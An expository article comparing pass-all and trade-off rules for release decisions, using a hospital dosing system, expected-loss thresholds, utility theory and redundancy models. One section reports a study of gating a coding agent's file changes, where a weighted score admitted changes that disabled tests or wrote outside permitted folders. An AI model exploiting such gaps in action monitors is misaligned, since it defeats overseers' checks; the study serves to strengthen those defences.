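# Requiring every component of a deployment decision to pass: the expected-loss argument and its conditions

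## Pass-all rules, trade-off rules and expected loss

A deployment decision is a choice between putting something, such as a drug, an aircraft part or a piece of software, into use and holding it back. Different people usually assess its parts or properties at different times, and someone must then combine the results into a single yes or no. A pass-all rule requires every component to pass, while a trade-off rule adds up the results so that a strong result on one component can make up for a weak one on another. Decision theorists compare such rules by the errors they lead to and the losses those errors cause.

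Suppose a hospital is about to install a system that sets drug doses and has three components: a dose calculator, a link to patient records, and an alarm that sounds when a clinician orders a dangerous dose. Each component has its own requirement and team of assessors. Releasing the system is worth 1 if all three components are acceptable and −19 if any are unacceptable, no matter how many. Withholding it is worth 0.

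These payoffs make every failure *non-compensable*, meaning that better performance in one component does not reduce the harm from a failure in another. For example, a more accurate calculator does not reduce the loss of 19 from a failed alarm. This is an assumption, and much of the argument depends on it. One could dispute it in a real hospital, where a more accurate calculator would leave fewer errors for the alarm to catch.

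### Three rules applied to the same results

Under a **pass-all rule**, the hospital sets a minimum passing score, or cutoff, for each component and releases the system only if every component reaches its cutoff. Under a **trade-off rule**, it combines the scores, usually in a weighted sum, and releases the system if the total is high enough. Under a **k-of-n rule**, it releases the system if at least k of the n components pass. In the literature, the pass-all rule is called conjunctive or non-compensatory, and the trade-off rule is called compensatory.

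Suppose each team scores its component from 0 to 100, and a component passes at 90. The trade-off rule requires an average of 92, and the k-of-n rule requires two of the three components to pass. The teams report 99 for the calculator, 97 for the link and 86 for the alarm. A hospital using the pass-all rule withholds the system because the alarm is four points short. A hospital using the trade-off rule releases it because the average is 94, and one using the k-of-n rule releases it because the calculator and the link pass.

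| Calculator, link, alarm | Average | Pass-all (90 each) | Trade-off (average 92) | Two of three (90 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99, 97, 86 | 94 | withhold | release | release |
| 99, 97, 65 | 87 | withhold | withhold | release |
| 91, 91, 91 | 91 | release | withhold | release |

When the alarm's score drops to 65, the average also drops, but the number of passes stays at two. A pass-all rule can also be less strict than a rule that requires a certain average. Three components that each barely pass with 91 satisfy the pass-all rule but miss the required average.

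Kohli and Jedidi (2005), in *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction*, show that the pass-all rule, like the trade-off rule, can be written as a sum. They study the rule "acceptable on at least t of m criteria", which is the pass-all rule when t = m and the disjunctive rule, under which passing any one criterion is enough, when t = 1. If xᵢ is 1 for a pass on criterion i and 0 for a fail, the rule is to accept when x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ ≥ t. So all three of the hospital's rules are sums, but the trade-off rule adds scores and the other two add pass/fail verdicts, which don't distinguish a 99 from a 91.

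Release rules often combine pass-all and trade-off rules. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026), on software releases for AI agents, sets out a rule that requires a release to pass every mandatory check and reach a minimum quality score. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026) screens models that monitor drivers' eyes for numerical accuracy after compilation, speed and a minimum safety profile. A model that fails one check is rejected, however well it does on the others, and the screen may reject every model.

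A pass-all rule can still allow trade-offs within a single component. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes an acceptance rule for a clinical triage model with three conditions, none of which a developer may trade against another. One condition concerns macro F1, the average across three patient classes of a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. A model can meet this condition with a macro F1 of 0.672, which it could reach by scoring 1 on two classes and 0.016 on the third, a score so low that the model almost never identifies that class correctly. Whether a rule permits trade-offs therefore depends on how its designers divide it into components.

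### The two errors and the release threshold

The hospital makes a **false release** if it deploys a system that has an unacceptable component, and a **false rejection** if it withholds a system whose components are all acceptable. A false release causes a loss of L and a sound release brings a benefit of B, both measured against not using the system. Here L is 19 and B is 1, so a false rejection forgoes a benefit of 1.

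Let P be the probability, on the evidence at hand, that all three components are acceptable. Release gains B with probability P and loses L with probability 1 − P, and withholding yields 0. So release does at least as well as withholding when

P × B ≥ (1 − P) × L.

Collecting the terms in P gives P × (L + B) ≥ L, and therefore

P ≥ L / (L + B).

The right-hand side is the **release threshold**, the lowest probability of acceptability at which release is at least as good as withholding. For the dosing system it is 19/20, or 0.95. At P = 0.97 the expected value of release is 0.97 − 0.57 = 0.40. At P = 0.90 it is 0.90 − 1.90 = −1.00, so the hospital should withhold the system even though it is probably acceptable.

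The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B. It is 0.5 when the two are equal and 0.99 when L is 99 times B. Analysts who use 0.5 by default are therefore assuming that L and B are equal, perhaps without meaning to. Kohli and Jedidi apply their rule to diagnosing breast tumours and remark that missing a malignant tumour is evidently the more serious mistake. They still classify at 0.5, and say openly that they are setting that difference aside.

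Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derive the threshold by starting from the loss caused by review. Their system either releases an answer or sends it to a human reviewer. If the loss from releasing a faulty answer is 1, the loss from review is a fraction c. The expected loss from release is then the probability of a fault, so the system should send the answer to review exactly when that probability exceeds c. This is the hospital's rule in different units, because releasing a sound answer saves c compared with review, and releasing a faulty one loses 1 − c. Substituting these values for B and L in B/(L + B) gives a tolerated fault probability of c, which is 0.05 for the dosing system.

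The derivation uses the **joint probability**, which is the probability that all three components are acceptable. It gives no separate cutoff for the calculator, the link or the alarm. Requiring a probability of at least 0.95 for each component is different from requiring a joint probability of at least 0.95.

### Requirement, evidence and rule

Discussions of release decisions often fail to distinguish between what must be true of the components, what the evidence shows, and the rule that turns evidence into a decision. Suppose the alarm is required to catch at least 99% of dangerous orders in use. Nobody can observe that rate before release, but the assessors can observe the alarm's record on, say, 200 simulated dangerous orders. The hospital might then adopt the rule that the alarm passes if it catches at least 198 of them.

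An alarm that would catch 99.2% of dangerous orders meets the 99% requirement, but if the simulated orders are independent of one another, it fails this test about 22% of the time. The test's **power**, the probability that it passes a component that meets its requirement, is therefore 0.78 for this alarm. An alarm that would catch 98% does not meet the requirement, yet it passes about 24% of the time. Moving the cutoff trades one kind of error for the other without changing the requirement. If the hospital raises the cutoff to 199 catches, the worse alarm passes only 9% of the time, but the power for the better alarm falls to 0.52.

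Educational testing has long separated the standard students must meet from the cutoff score on the test. *Optimal cutting scores using a linear loss function* (1977) first fixes a value on the latent variable, the underlying ability that a test measures with error, to separate suitable students from unsuitable ones. It then computes the cutoff score that minimises risk, and demonstrates the procedure on a statistics test that 167 students took. The standard comes from a judgment about what students need to be able to do, while the cutoff also depends on how well the test measures that ability and how serious each kind of mistake is.

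The payoffs for the dosing system require all three components to work, but they do not by themselves require all three to pass their tests. A hospital could accept that any single failure would be a disaster and still base its decision on a combined estimate of whether a failure is present. The two requirements differ because the tests contain measurement error, which in test selection also undermines the usual argument for separate cutoffs.

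### Different requirements and repeated checks

When independent checks of one requirement agree that it probably holds, the combined probability rises, but when each check covers a different requirement, the probability that all of them hold is lower than the probability for any one. Suppose two teams examine the alarm, each starting from even odds and using evidence that is independent of the other's given whether the alarm is acceptable. If both arrive at a probability of 0.8 that it is acceptable, the combined probability is 0.94, as Tammet and colleagues calculate for two such reports on one question. If instead one team reports 0.8 for the alarm and the other reports 0.8 for the record link, and the two components are independent, the probability that both are acceptable is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

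School systems blur this distinction when they use the phrase "multiple measures". *Multiple Measures and Classroom Decisions* finds at least three meanings of the phrase: measures of different constructs, different measures of the same construct, and several chances to pass the same test. In its example, Louisiana let students who had met every other graduation requirement retake the exit exam until they passed. This is a one-of-n rule for a single requirement, even when students must meet every requirement to graduate.

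The effect of a k-of-n rule depends on whether the tests cover the same component or different ones. Requiring two passes out of three tests of the alarm may be a sensible way to allow for one mistaken test. If the three tests instead cover the calculator, the link and the alarm, the same rule would let the hospital install a system with no working alarm. The economists Sah and Stiglitz's work on screening concerns several votes on the same candidate, and *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) extends it to automated reviewers.

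### Where the distinction comes from

The contrast between the two kinds of rule developed in several fields, partly for different purposes. In psychology it began as a description of how people judge. Kohli and Jedidi trace conjunctive and disjunctive rules to H. M. Johnson in 1935, through a 1951 paper by Coombs. Researchers usually assumed that an option's worth is a linear function of its attributes, which is a trade-off rule. In *The Use of Nonlinear, Noncompensatory Models in Decision Making* (1970), Einhorn approximated conjunctive and disjunctive rules with nonlinear functions, which fitted certain decision data better than the linear model did.

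A good fit is weak evidence about which rule is at work, though. Kohli and Jedidi fitted both kinds of rule to data on 569 tumours, 212 of them malignant, using seven characteristics of the cells. A rule that required any two of the seven signs and an ordinary weighted sum fitted almost equally well. Yet for one combination of characteristics that did not occur in the sample, the weighted sum gave a probability of malignancy of 0.0016, while the two-sign rule gave a probability above one half. Two rules can therefore agree on nearly every observed case and still disagree sharply on a lopsided one, such as a system with two excellent components and one bad one.

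In personnel and educational selection, the same contrast concerns what an institution should do. Iowa State University's *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* describes the two standard designs. A compensatory system applies one cutoff to a composite of all the predictors. A multiple-hurdle system applies cutoffs in sequence and rejects an applicant at the first failure. This sequence saves the employer the cost of later tests for applicants who fail early, which a pass-all rule alone does not.

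Multi-criteria decision analysis, the branch of operational research that helps people choose, rank or sort options on several criteria, arrived at a similar division. Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, associates one family of methods with Keeney and Raiffa's work of 1976. These methods score each option by summing its weighted results. Another family, which goes back to Roy in 1968, uses "outranking" relations, which compare options with one another, or with a reference profile, criterion by criterion. The non-compensatory sorting model that Bouyssou and Marchant characterised in 2007 comes from this second tradition. It accepts an option that has good values on a *sufficient coalition* of criteria, meaning any set that the decision-maker regards as enough.

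Sufficient coalitions give a compact way to write the hospital's rules. Under the pass-all rule, the only sufficient coalition is the full set of three. Under the two-of-three rule, every pair is sufficient. The hospital could also require the alarm and at least one of the other two to pass, which is neither a pass-all rule nor a k-of-n rule. Ersek Uyanık gives 168 possible families of sufficient coalitions for four criteria and more than 2.4 trillion for seven. In this field, then, "non-compensatory" covers far more than "everything must pass". It means that the degree of success on one criterion cannot make up for failure on another, and it leaves open how many failures the decision-maker will accept.

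### Three positions

People who accept the payoffs of the dosing example still disagree about which rule the hospital should adopt. Some hold that it should release the system only if each component passes its own assessment, because any one failure causes the whole loss. Others hold that it should combine the results and let strong evidence for one component offset weak evidence for another, because separate cutoffs discard information. A third position is to limit the chance that at least one component is unacceptable, here to 5%, and to choose the component cutoffs together to meet that limit. Kroc and Olvera Astivia make a related recommendation for psychological scales, where researchers usually set cutoffs one subscale at a time.

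## The case for requiring every component to pass

The argument for a pass-all rule is simplest when the hospital knows the true state of every component before it decides. Each of the three components is either acceptable or unacceptable, so the system has eight possible states. Releasing the system is better than withholding it only when all three components are acceptable. A pass-all rule therefore makes the best decision in every state, because it releases in that one and withholds in the other seven.

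This reasoning doesn't depend on probabilities. Any other rule must either release the system in some state where a component has failed or withhold it when all three work. Such a rule does worse in those states and no better in the others. The size of L, the loss from a false release, matters only when the hospital is uncertain whether all three components work. If the hospital knows, the best rule is the same whether L is 0.1 or 19, because releasing a system with a failed component is worse than withholding it either way.

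Suppose the hospital uses a trade-off rule instead. It gives each component a weight of one third, counts a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and installs the system if the weighted total is at least 0.6. A system with a working calculator, a working record link and a failed alarm scores 2/3, so the hospital installs it and loses 19.

| Failed components | Number of states | Weighted total | Payoff under trade-off rule (0.6) | Payoff under pass-all rule |
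|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 3 | 0.67 | −19 | 0 |
| Two | 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two rules' payoffs differ only when exactly one component has failed, which is the most common kind of failure in well-made systems. If each component is acceptable with probability 0.95, independently of the others, exactly one fails in about 13.5% of systems and two or more fail in 0.7%. Over many such systems, the pass-all rule has an average payoff of 0.86 and the trade-off rule has an average payoff of −1.71, which is worse for the hospital than installing nothing.

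Recent work on AI agents (programs that take actions such as making payments or editing files) uses the same argument. *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) describes an online platform whose software proposes to disable a user's account. The account has been flagged repeatedly, resembles known malicious accounts and has a suspicious history, and the model is highly confident, so the weighted score is above the threshold for action. But nobody has verified the context, and another person may have taken over the user's device. If verification is required, the platform should ask for more information, however high the score is.

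*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) describes such requirements as constraints. An agent may act only if the action is within its authority, within budget and based on valid evidence, so the permitted actions are the intersection of three sets. Besanson still sees a use for weighted scores in choosing among permitted actions. Similarly, if two dosing systems both met every requirement, the hospital could not use the pass-all rule to choose between them, but it might be able to use a weighted score.

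### When a weighted sum gives the same decisions

The trade-off rule in the table went wrong because its required total was too low. A weighted sum of pass/fail results can reproduce the pass-all rule exactly, as Kohli and Jedidi's version does.

For the general condition, give component i a weight wᵢ greater than 0, with xᵢ again 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let W be the sum of all the weights and m the smallest of them. The hospital releases the system when

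w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ c,

where c is the required total. This rule agrees with the pass-all rule in every state exactly when

W − m < c ≤ W.

A system with no failures totals W, so the hospital releases it only if c is at most W. A system with at least one failure totals at most W − m, where m is the smallest weight, and it reaches that total when the component with that weight is the only one to fail. The hospital therefore withholds every system with a failure exactly when c is above W − m.

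With three weights of 1/3, the required total must be above 2/3 and no higher than 1, so 0.6 is too low and 0.7 is enough. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the required total must be above 0.8, because failing the least important component lowers the total by only 0.2.

The permitted range for the required total shrinks as the number of components grows. For 20 equally weighted components, the required total must be above 0.95. Suppose the hospital sets it at 0.7 for three components and later adds a fourth, giving each a weight of 1/4 but leaving the required total unchanged. Three passes out of four now total 0.75, so the hospital would release a system with a failed component. A rule that requires every component to pass needs no adjustment when components are added.

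### Two versions of the condition, and a stronger claim

Besanson and Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, state this condition in forms that look different. Besanson adds up passes, as above, and proves that a system with a failed check can get through exactly when the required total is at most W − m. Zabolotnii adds up the weights of the failures and refuses an action when their total reaches a threshold t. This rule agrees with a pass-all rule exactly when 0 < t ≤ m.

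The two results are equivalent because the risk total is W minus the total for passes. Refusing when the risk total is t or more is the same as releasing only when the total for passes is above W − t. If t is at most m, then W − t is at least W − m, so a system with any failure cannot be released. Requiring t to be above 0 corresponds to requiring c to be at most W. If t were 0 or less, the rule would refuse every system.

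Zabolotnii's proof covers agreement between rules on a given collection of cases, and it assumes that for each check the collection includes a case that fails only that check. Without such cases, people can't rely on a rule's record to judge it. If none of the hospital's past systems had exactly one failure, a required total of 0.6 would match the pass-all rule on all of them, but it could still let the hospital install a later system whose only failure is a broken alarm.

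Besanson originally made the stronger claim that, under any score that rises whenever a component improves, some system with a failed component can reach the required total if any system can. A reviewer refuted this with an example of three components, each with a weight of 1, and a required total of 2.5, where a system with one failed component can reach only 2. Besanson then replaced the claim with the condition above.

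Lavi makes a similar claim, that no choice of weights can guarantee that a failed requirement blocks an action unless the designer turns the score into an explicit set of hard constraints. The proof assumes that when an action fails one requirement, its other signals are strong enough to reach the required total by themselves. They are not when the required total is above W − m, so three weights of 1/3 with a required total of 0.7 are a counterexample. One could reply that such a score already is a set of hard constraints, but that would make the claim true by definition. Lavi and Zabolotnii both give a better reason to write the rule as a pass-all rule, which is that a refusal then shows which requirement failed, while a total of 0.67 does not.

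Lavi's claim is more plausible for graded scores, which the paper's definition of a scoring system allows. Suppose again that the hospital scores each component from 0 to 100 and passes it at 90. A system that scores 90 on all three components passes under the pass-all rule, so a weighted average that gives the same decisions must have a passing threshold of 90 or lower. A system that scores 89 on one component and 100 on the other two fails under the pass-all rule, so its weighted average must be below 90. This happens only if the failed component has more than 10/11 of the weight. The same condition applies whichever component fails, but at most one component can have that much weight, so no choice of weights reproduces the pass-all rule.

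Partial credit for a failed check also weakens the guarantee. Besanson's checks return one of five verdicts, which count from 1 for "admit" to 0 for "block". "Escalate", which holds the action until a person has looked at it, counts as 0.25. When Besanson first tested the condition on all verdicts that hold an action, its predictions were wrong in 25 of 800 trials because an escalated check still added a quarter of its weight to the total. With three weights of 1/3, an action with one escalation can total 0.75, so the required total would have to be above 0.75, instead of 2/3, to guarantee that the action is held.

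### Zabolotnii's test on a coding agent

Zabolotnii measured how much difference the condition makes for an AI agent that writes software. Three detectors check each file change the agent proposes, looking for writes outside the permitted folders, for passwords and other secrets, and for changes that disable the software's tests. Zabolotnii constructed 174 cases, 87 with a fault and 87 matching changes without one. The policy requires the system to block 63 of the faults and send the other 24 to a human reviewer.

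The study compared a pass-all rule with a weighted score whose settings came from a worked example in a vendor's documentation. The weights were 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the refusal threshold was 0.6. No single weight reaches 0.6, so a change that sets off only one detector always gets through. The score admitted 56 of the 63 cases that the system should have blocked, and all 24 that needed review. The seven it blocked each set off two detectors with a combined weight of 0.70.

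The pass-all rule admitted 7 of the 87 faults on the first run, all of which needed review. Zabolotnii then widened the detector for disabled tests, and the rule admitted none on the second run.

Zabolotnii also tried 114 settings of the weighted score, combining six ways of assigning the three weights with 19 thresholds. Thirty of them matched the pass-all rule in every case, including two harmless changes that both rules refused because the detector wrongly flagged encoded text as a secret. In all thirty settings the threshold was at most 0.25, the smallest weight, as the condition predicts. The figure of 30 out of 114 depends on which thresholds Zabolotnii included, so it doesn't show how often companies choose suitable settings. The vendor's example did badly because its threshold was too high, so it isn't evidence against weighted scores with a suitable threshold. The same vendor's guidance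 on guardrails sets a separate threshold for each hazard.

A second set of cases revealed many more gaps in the detectors. OpenAI's Codex, a coding model, wrote 124 cases from a description of the policy and the three checks, without access to the detectors or the earlier cases. The pass-all rule and the tuned score admitted the same 35 of the 79 faults in this set, and the vendor's settings admitted 78. Some of the 35 were fake credentials that the detector ignores by design, faults the detectors were not meant to catch, or errors in the test setup. Excluding these, Zabolotnii counted 16 misses among 62 faults, or about a quarter. The misses included passwords inside connection addresses and settings that stop the software from finding its tests.

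Tuning the weights could not have caught these faults, because no rule can use a detector that is missing. Besanson found the same with a different set of checks, none of which covered values that were wrong but plausible. The combined system caught none of those values. Likewise, if a hospital has no test for dangerous drug interactions, requiring all its other tests to pass does not protect against them.

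All the study's cases are artificial and concern a single task, and the pass-all rule's perfect result comes from the cases that Zabolotnii had used to improve the detectors. The detectors' code is private, so other researchers cannot rerun the original test. The equivalence between the two rules is proved and does not depend on these details, but the study cannot show how many faults either rule would let through in real use.

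### The utility functions behind the argument

A short formula gives the payoffs of the dosing system. If xᵢ is now 1 for an acceptable component and 0 for an unacceptable one, releasing the system is worth

20 × x₁x₂x₃ − 19.

The product is 1 if all three components are acceptable and 0 otherwise. Engineers call this a **series system**, one that works only if every part works. Under uncertainty, the product's average value is the joint probability that all three are acceptable, which the hospital compares with its release threshold of 0.95.

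A trade-off rule corresponds to a utility function that adds attributes instead of multiplying them. Abbas (2010) explains in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* that with an additive function, the same gain in one attribute always makes up for a given loss in another, whatever the levels of both.

Keeney and Raiffa's theory covers both adding and multiplying. It applies when a person's preferences among gambles on one attribute do not depend on the levels of the others, a condition known as utility independence. Suppose there are two attributes, whose separate utilities u₁ and u₂ each run from 0 to 1. The overall utility is then

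u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

Here k₁ is the utility of having the first attribute at its best and the second at its worst, and k₂ is the utility of the reverse. If k₁ and k₂ sum to 1, the last term disappears and the function is additive. If both are 0, only the product remains. If the dosing system had only a calculator and an alarm, k₁ and k₂ would both be 0, because a perfect calculator with a failed alarm, or the reverse, is worth no more than a system in which neither works. The formula for three or more attributes is longer, but it also approaches a plain product as the corresponding constants shrink to zero.

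When graded utilities are multiplied, a high value on one attribute can make up for a low value on another unless the low value is zero, so the product is not a pass-all rule. Abbas gives the example of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, whose value is a product of terms for the bread, the peanut butter, the jelly and the ratio of the two fillings. Without bread the sandwich is worthless, however good the filling. But bread half as thick as the ideal reduces its value by only a quarter, and a better filling can make up for that. Multiplication gives a pass-all rule for the dosing system because each component there counts as either 0 or 1.

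Some decision analysts reach the same product by treating utility as a probability. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, show that someone who accepts Savage's axioms, a standard foundation for expected utility, should choose the action most likely to meet an uncertain target. Bordley and Kirkwood (2004), in *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets*, apply this approach to several attributes, with a utility that depends only on which targets an option meets. In some situations their conditions resemble those for series and parallel failures in engineering. In the series case, an option is valuable only if it meets every target, so the best option is the one most likely to meet them all.

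That joint probability also depends on how the attributes vary together. Tsetlin and Winkler (2007), in *Decision Making with Multiattribute Performance Targets*, model uncertain, related targets and performance levels, and work out when a closer relation is beneficial. Suppose each of the hospital's three components has a probability of 0.95 of meeting its target. If the components are independent, the joint probability is 0.857, which is below the release threshold, so the hospital should withhold the system. If they always meet or miss their targets together, the joint probability is 0.95, which just reaches the threshold.

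Not every utility function fits this description. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* (Tsetlin and Winkler, 2006) shows that some functions of several attributes do not have the mathematical form of a joint probability distribution. One example is a utility function for two alarms when either is enough, because the second alarm adds value only if the first fails. When an option has to meet every target, by contrast, success on one target never makes success on another less valuable.

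### Complementary parts in economics

Economists use the same product to describe production. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, takes the name from the seals that malfunctioned in the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In the model a firm must complete n tasks, and its expected output is

E(y) = kᵃ × (q₁q₂ … qₙ) × nB.

Here k is the firm's capital, and the exponent a determines how much output rises with capital. The share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after worker i does task i is qᵢ. B is the output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake. Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that a firm cannot replace one good worker with several mediocre ones.

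Under these assumptions, a good worker is worth more to a firm whose other workers are also good. Suppose two workers have a q of 0.9, two have a q of 0.6, and two firms each need two workers. If the good workers join one firm and the weaker ones join the other, the products are 0.81 and 0.36, which sum to 1.17. If each firm has one of each, both products are 0.54 and the sum is 1.08.

In the dosing system, a weak component lowers the joint probability that all three are acceptable by more when the other two are strong. Raising the alarm's probability of being acceptable from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.049 to the joint probability if the other two components are at 0.99, but only 0.0125 if they are at 0.5. Under a trade-off rule, by contrast, high scores on the calculator and the link let the hospital accept a worse alarm. *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2007) makes a similar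 point about production chains, where a problem at any stage can greatly reduce output if the inputs complement one another.

Kremer's model does not by itself justify a pass-all rule, though, because q is an average. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins one product in 20, or one who always takes 5% off a product's value. Three workers of the second kind would always make a product worth 86% of its full value, and the firm should sell it. Kremer also gives the example of slightly imperfect garments, which are still worth selling at half price. A pass-all rule needs the further assumption that a failure makes release worse than withholding, as it did for Challenger.

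### What the argument assumes

The argument first assumed that any failure causes the whole loss of 19. When the components' states are known, a pass-all rule is right as long as every possible failure makes release worse than withholding, which can be true even if losses add up from one failure to the next. But some failures may not be that serious. If clinicians could enter patient records by hand whenever the link failed, the system might still be worth 0.3 without it. The hospital should then install the system even with a failed link, and it would lose that 0.3 if it followed a rule requiring the link to work.

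The argument also assumed that no component can substitute for another. This would be false if the hospital had a back-up alarm.

Finally, the argument assumed that the hospital knows the true state of each component. In practice, it has only test results, which are sometimes wrong. A system can pass every test and still have an unacceptable component, so comparing the eight known states is not enough to determine which rule the hospital should use.

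## The case for trading components off

In the dosing system, any one failure causes the full loss of 19, and no component can take over another's function. Many systems lack one or both of these features. Supporters of trade-off rules argue that a pass-all rule withholds some good systems of this kind and releases some bad ones. They also argue that trade-offs can be justified even in the dosing system, because in expected-utility theory a large enough benefit can justify some risk of any finite loss.

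### Losses that add up

Suppose a company is about to release a software suite with an accounting module, a payroll module and a report printer. The modules are sound and worth 5 each. The printer is faulty and wastes customers' time, a loss of 2, but it does not affect the modules. Releasing the suite is worth 5 + 5 − 2 = 8. Under a pass-all rule, the company withholds the suite because of the printer and gains nothing.

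The suite's utility function is additive, with one term for each component. Decision analysts can check whether someone's utility is additive by asking them to compare two gambles on a pair of components. In the first, a coin toss decides whether both components work or both fail. In the second, the toss decides which one works and which one fails. Each component has an even chance of working in both gambles, so a person with additive utility is indifferent between them.

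The table gives the average payoffs for three pairs. Each software module is worth 5 if it works and, for this comparison, −2 if it fails. The other two rows use the hospital's payoffs of 1 and −19.

| Pair of components | Both work or both fail | Exactly one works |
|---|---|---|
| Two modules whose values add up | 3 | 3 |
| Calculator and alarm, both essential | −9 | −19 |
| Two alarms, either one enough | −9 | 1 |

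With a calculator and an alarm, the hospital would rather have both fail at the same time, because one failure does as much harm as two. With two alarms, it would rather have them fail at different times. In Keeney and Raiffa's formula, the coefficient of the product u₁u₂ is 1 for the calculator and alarm, −1 for the two alarms, and 0 for the modules, so only the modules have a value that is a plain sum.

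When the suite's value is the sum of its components' values, the company can add up the components' expected values, whether or not the faults are related. A component that brings a benefit b when sound and a loss l when faulty is worth including if it is sound with probability at least l/(l + b). This is the release threshold applied to one component. The threshold is 2/3 for a printer worth 1 when sound and −2 when faulty, and 0.8 for a payroll module worth 5 when sound and −20 when it pays staff the wrong amounts. The decision does not depend on the probability that the whole suite is free of faults.

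Defenders of pass-all rules reply that the company should decide about separable parts separately. It gains 10 if it leaves out the printer and 8 if it releases everything. On this view, the trade-off rule is wrong to let the gains from two good modules offset the harm from a component that makes customers worse off. The reply succeeds whenever the company can remove the faulty part without losing anything else.

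A pass-all rule gives the wrong answer when removing a faulty component is impossible or loses more value than the fault does. Releasing the suite with the faulty printer is worth 8 to customers. If taking out the printer would delay the suite and lower its value by 3, to 7, the company should release it with the fault. If the other modules cannot start without the printer, the company should still release the suite, because releasing nothing is worth 0.

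The company can only call a fault minor by comparing it with the value of the modules, which is already a trade-off. A defender would therefore be relying on a trade-off to argue that the company set the wrong requirement because a fault that reduces the suite's value by 2 should not block a suite worth 10. When losses add up and the parts have to ship together, the company also needs to total the losses. Six such faults would make the suite worth −2, and a company that dismissed each of them as minor would release it anyway.

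### Components that back each other up

Suppose a hospital has two alarms that check the same drug orders, and each misses 10% of the dangerous ones. If the misses are independent, a dangerous order gets past both alarms 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. A rule that every alarm must miss less than 5% would reject this pair but accept a single alarm that misses 4%, which lets through four times as many dangerous orders.

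Engineers call the two alarms a **parallel system**, which works as long as at least one of its parts works. An extra part can keep a parallel system working when the others fail, whereas in a series system it is one more part whose failure stops the whole system. Setting a separate cutoff for each alarm doesn't account for this difference.

The right rule for independent alarms is a trade-off rule. If the hospital wants at most 1% of dangerous orders to get past both, it can accept two alarms that each miss 10%, or one that misses 20% together with one that misses 5%. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

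log m₁ + log m₂ ≤ log 0.01,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates. In base 10, the equal pair scores −1 − 1 = −2 and the unequal pair scores −0.7 − 1.3 = −2. A better second alarm makes up exactly for a worse first one.

The calculation depends heavily on the alarms failing independently. If both use the same list of drugs, a drug missing from the list will get past both. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define such failures as multiple failures due to a shared cause and warn that they can undo the effects of redundancy. They trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to the US nuclear regulator's 1975 Reactor Safety Study.

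In the beta-factor model, a standard way to allow for shared causes, engineers assume that a fixed share of each part's failures strikes all the parts at once. Suppose this share is a fifth. Each alarm then misses 2% of dangerous orders for a reason that also defeats the other alarm, and 8% for reasons of its own. The pair misses about

0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0264,

or 2.6%, which is more than twice the figure for independent alarms but still better than the single alarm's 4%.

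| Share of misses with a common cause | Two alarms miss | Three alarms miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| One fifth | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| One half | 5.3% | 5.0% |

The pair loses its advantage over the single alarm once the common share reaches about 36%. If misses were independent, a third alarm would cut the combined miss rate by a factor of ten, but with a common share of one fifth, the rate cannot fall below 2% however many alarms the hospital adds. Giving one alarm a different drug list would help more than adding a third alarm.

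Testing the alarms separately doesn't show what share of their misses have a common cause. If each alarm misses 10% of test orders, the share that gets past both could be 1% or 10%. To find out, the hospital has to run both alarms on the same dangerous orders and count those that get past both. Out of 1,000 such orders, about 10 should get past both if the misses are independent, and about 26 if a fifth of each alarm's misses have a common cause.

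Most real systems are mixed, with some parts in series and others in parallel. Suppose the dosing system needs its calculator, its record link and at least one of two alarms. The calculator and the link are each acceptable with probability 0.99, and each alarm with probability 0.90. If all four are independent, at least one alarm is acceptable with probability 0.99, so the system has everything it needs with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.970. This is above the release threshold of 0.95, so the hospital should install the system. If a fifth of the alarms' failures have a common cause, the probability is 0.954, still just above the threshold. With a single alarm that is acceptable with probability 0.96, it is only 0.941, and the hospital should withhold the system. A rule that requires 0.95 for every component would lead to the wrong decision in all three cases, because it rejects the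 0.90 alarms and accepts the 0.96 one.

Defenders of pass-all rules reply that the hospital should treat the two alarms as one requirement. It needs a working calculator, a working link and at least one working alarm, and it can insist on all three. This approach works for a wide range of systems. As long as repairing a part never makes the system worse, engineers can list the smallest sets of parts whose joint failure makes the system fail, and then require at least one working part in each set. For example, if a plant needs any two of its three pumps, the sets are the three pairs. When two pumps fail, one pair has no working pump, so the plant does not meet the requirement.

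The reply correctly describes what must be true of the system. It also allows much of what supporters of trade-offs want, because within each group a strong alarm can now make up for a weak one. The hospital must also change how it assesses the alarms. Two teams that each certify one alarm cannot certify the pair, since neither measures how often both alarms miss the same order.

### Why every finite loss has a price

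Neither argument so far applies to the original dosing system. The remaining argument for trade-offs concerns the size of the loss. It starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility, in particular the **continuity axiom**.

Suppose a person ranks three outcomes as best, middle and worst. Under the continuity axiom, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which the person is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p.

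The hospital's best outcome is a sound release, its worst is a false release, and withholding the system falls between them. The probability p is then the release threshold. A loss of 19 gives a threshold of 0.95, and a loss of 999,999 would give 0.999999. The axiom therefore implies that the threshold is always below 1 and that the hospital should accept some small risk of a false release, however terrible the loss.

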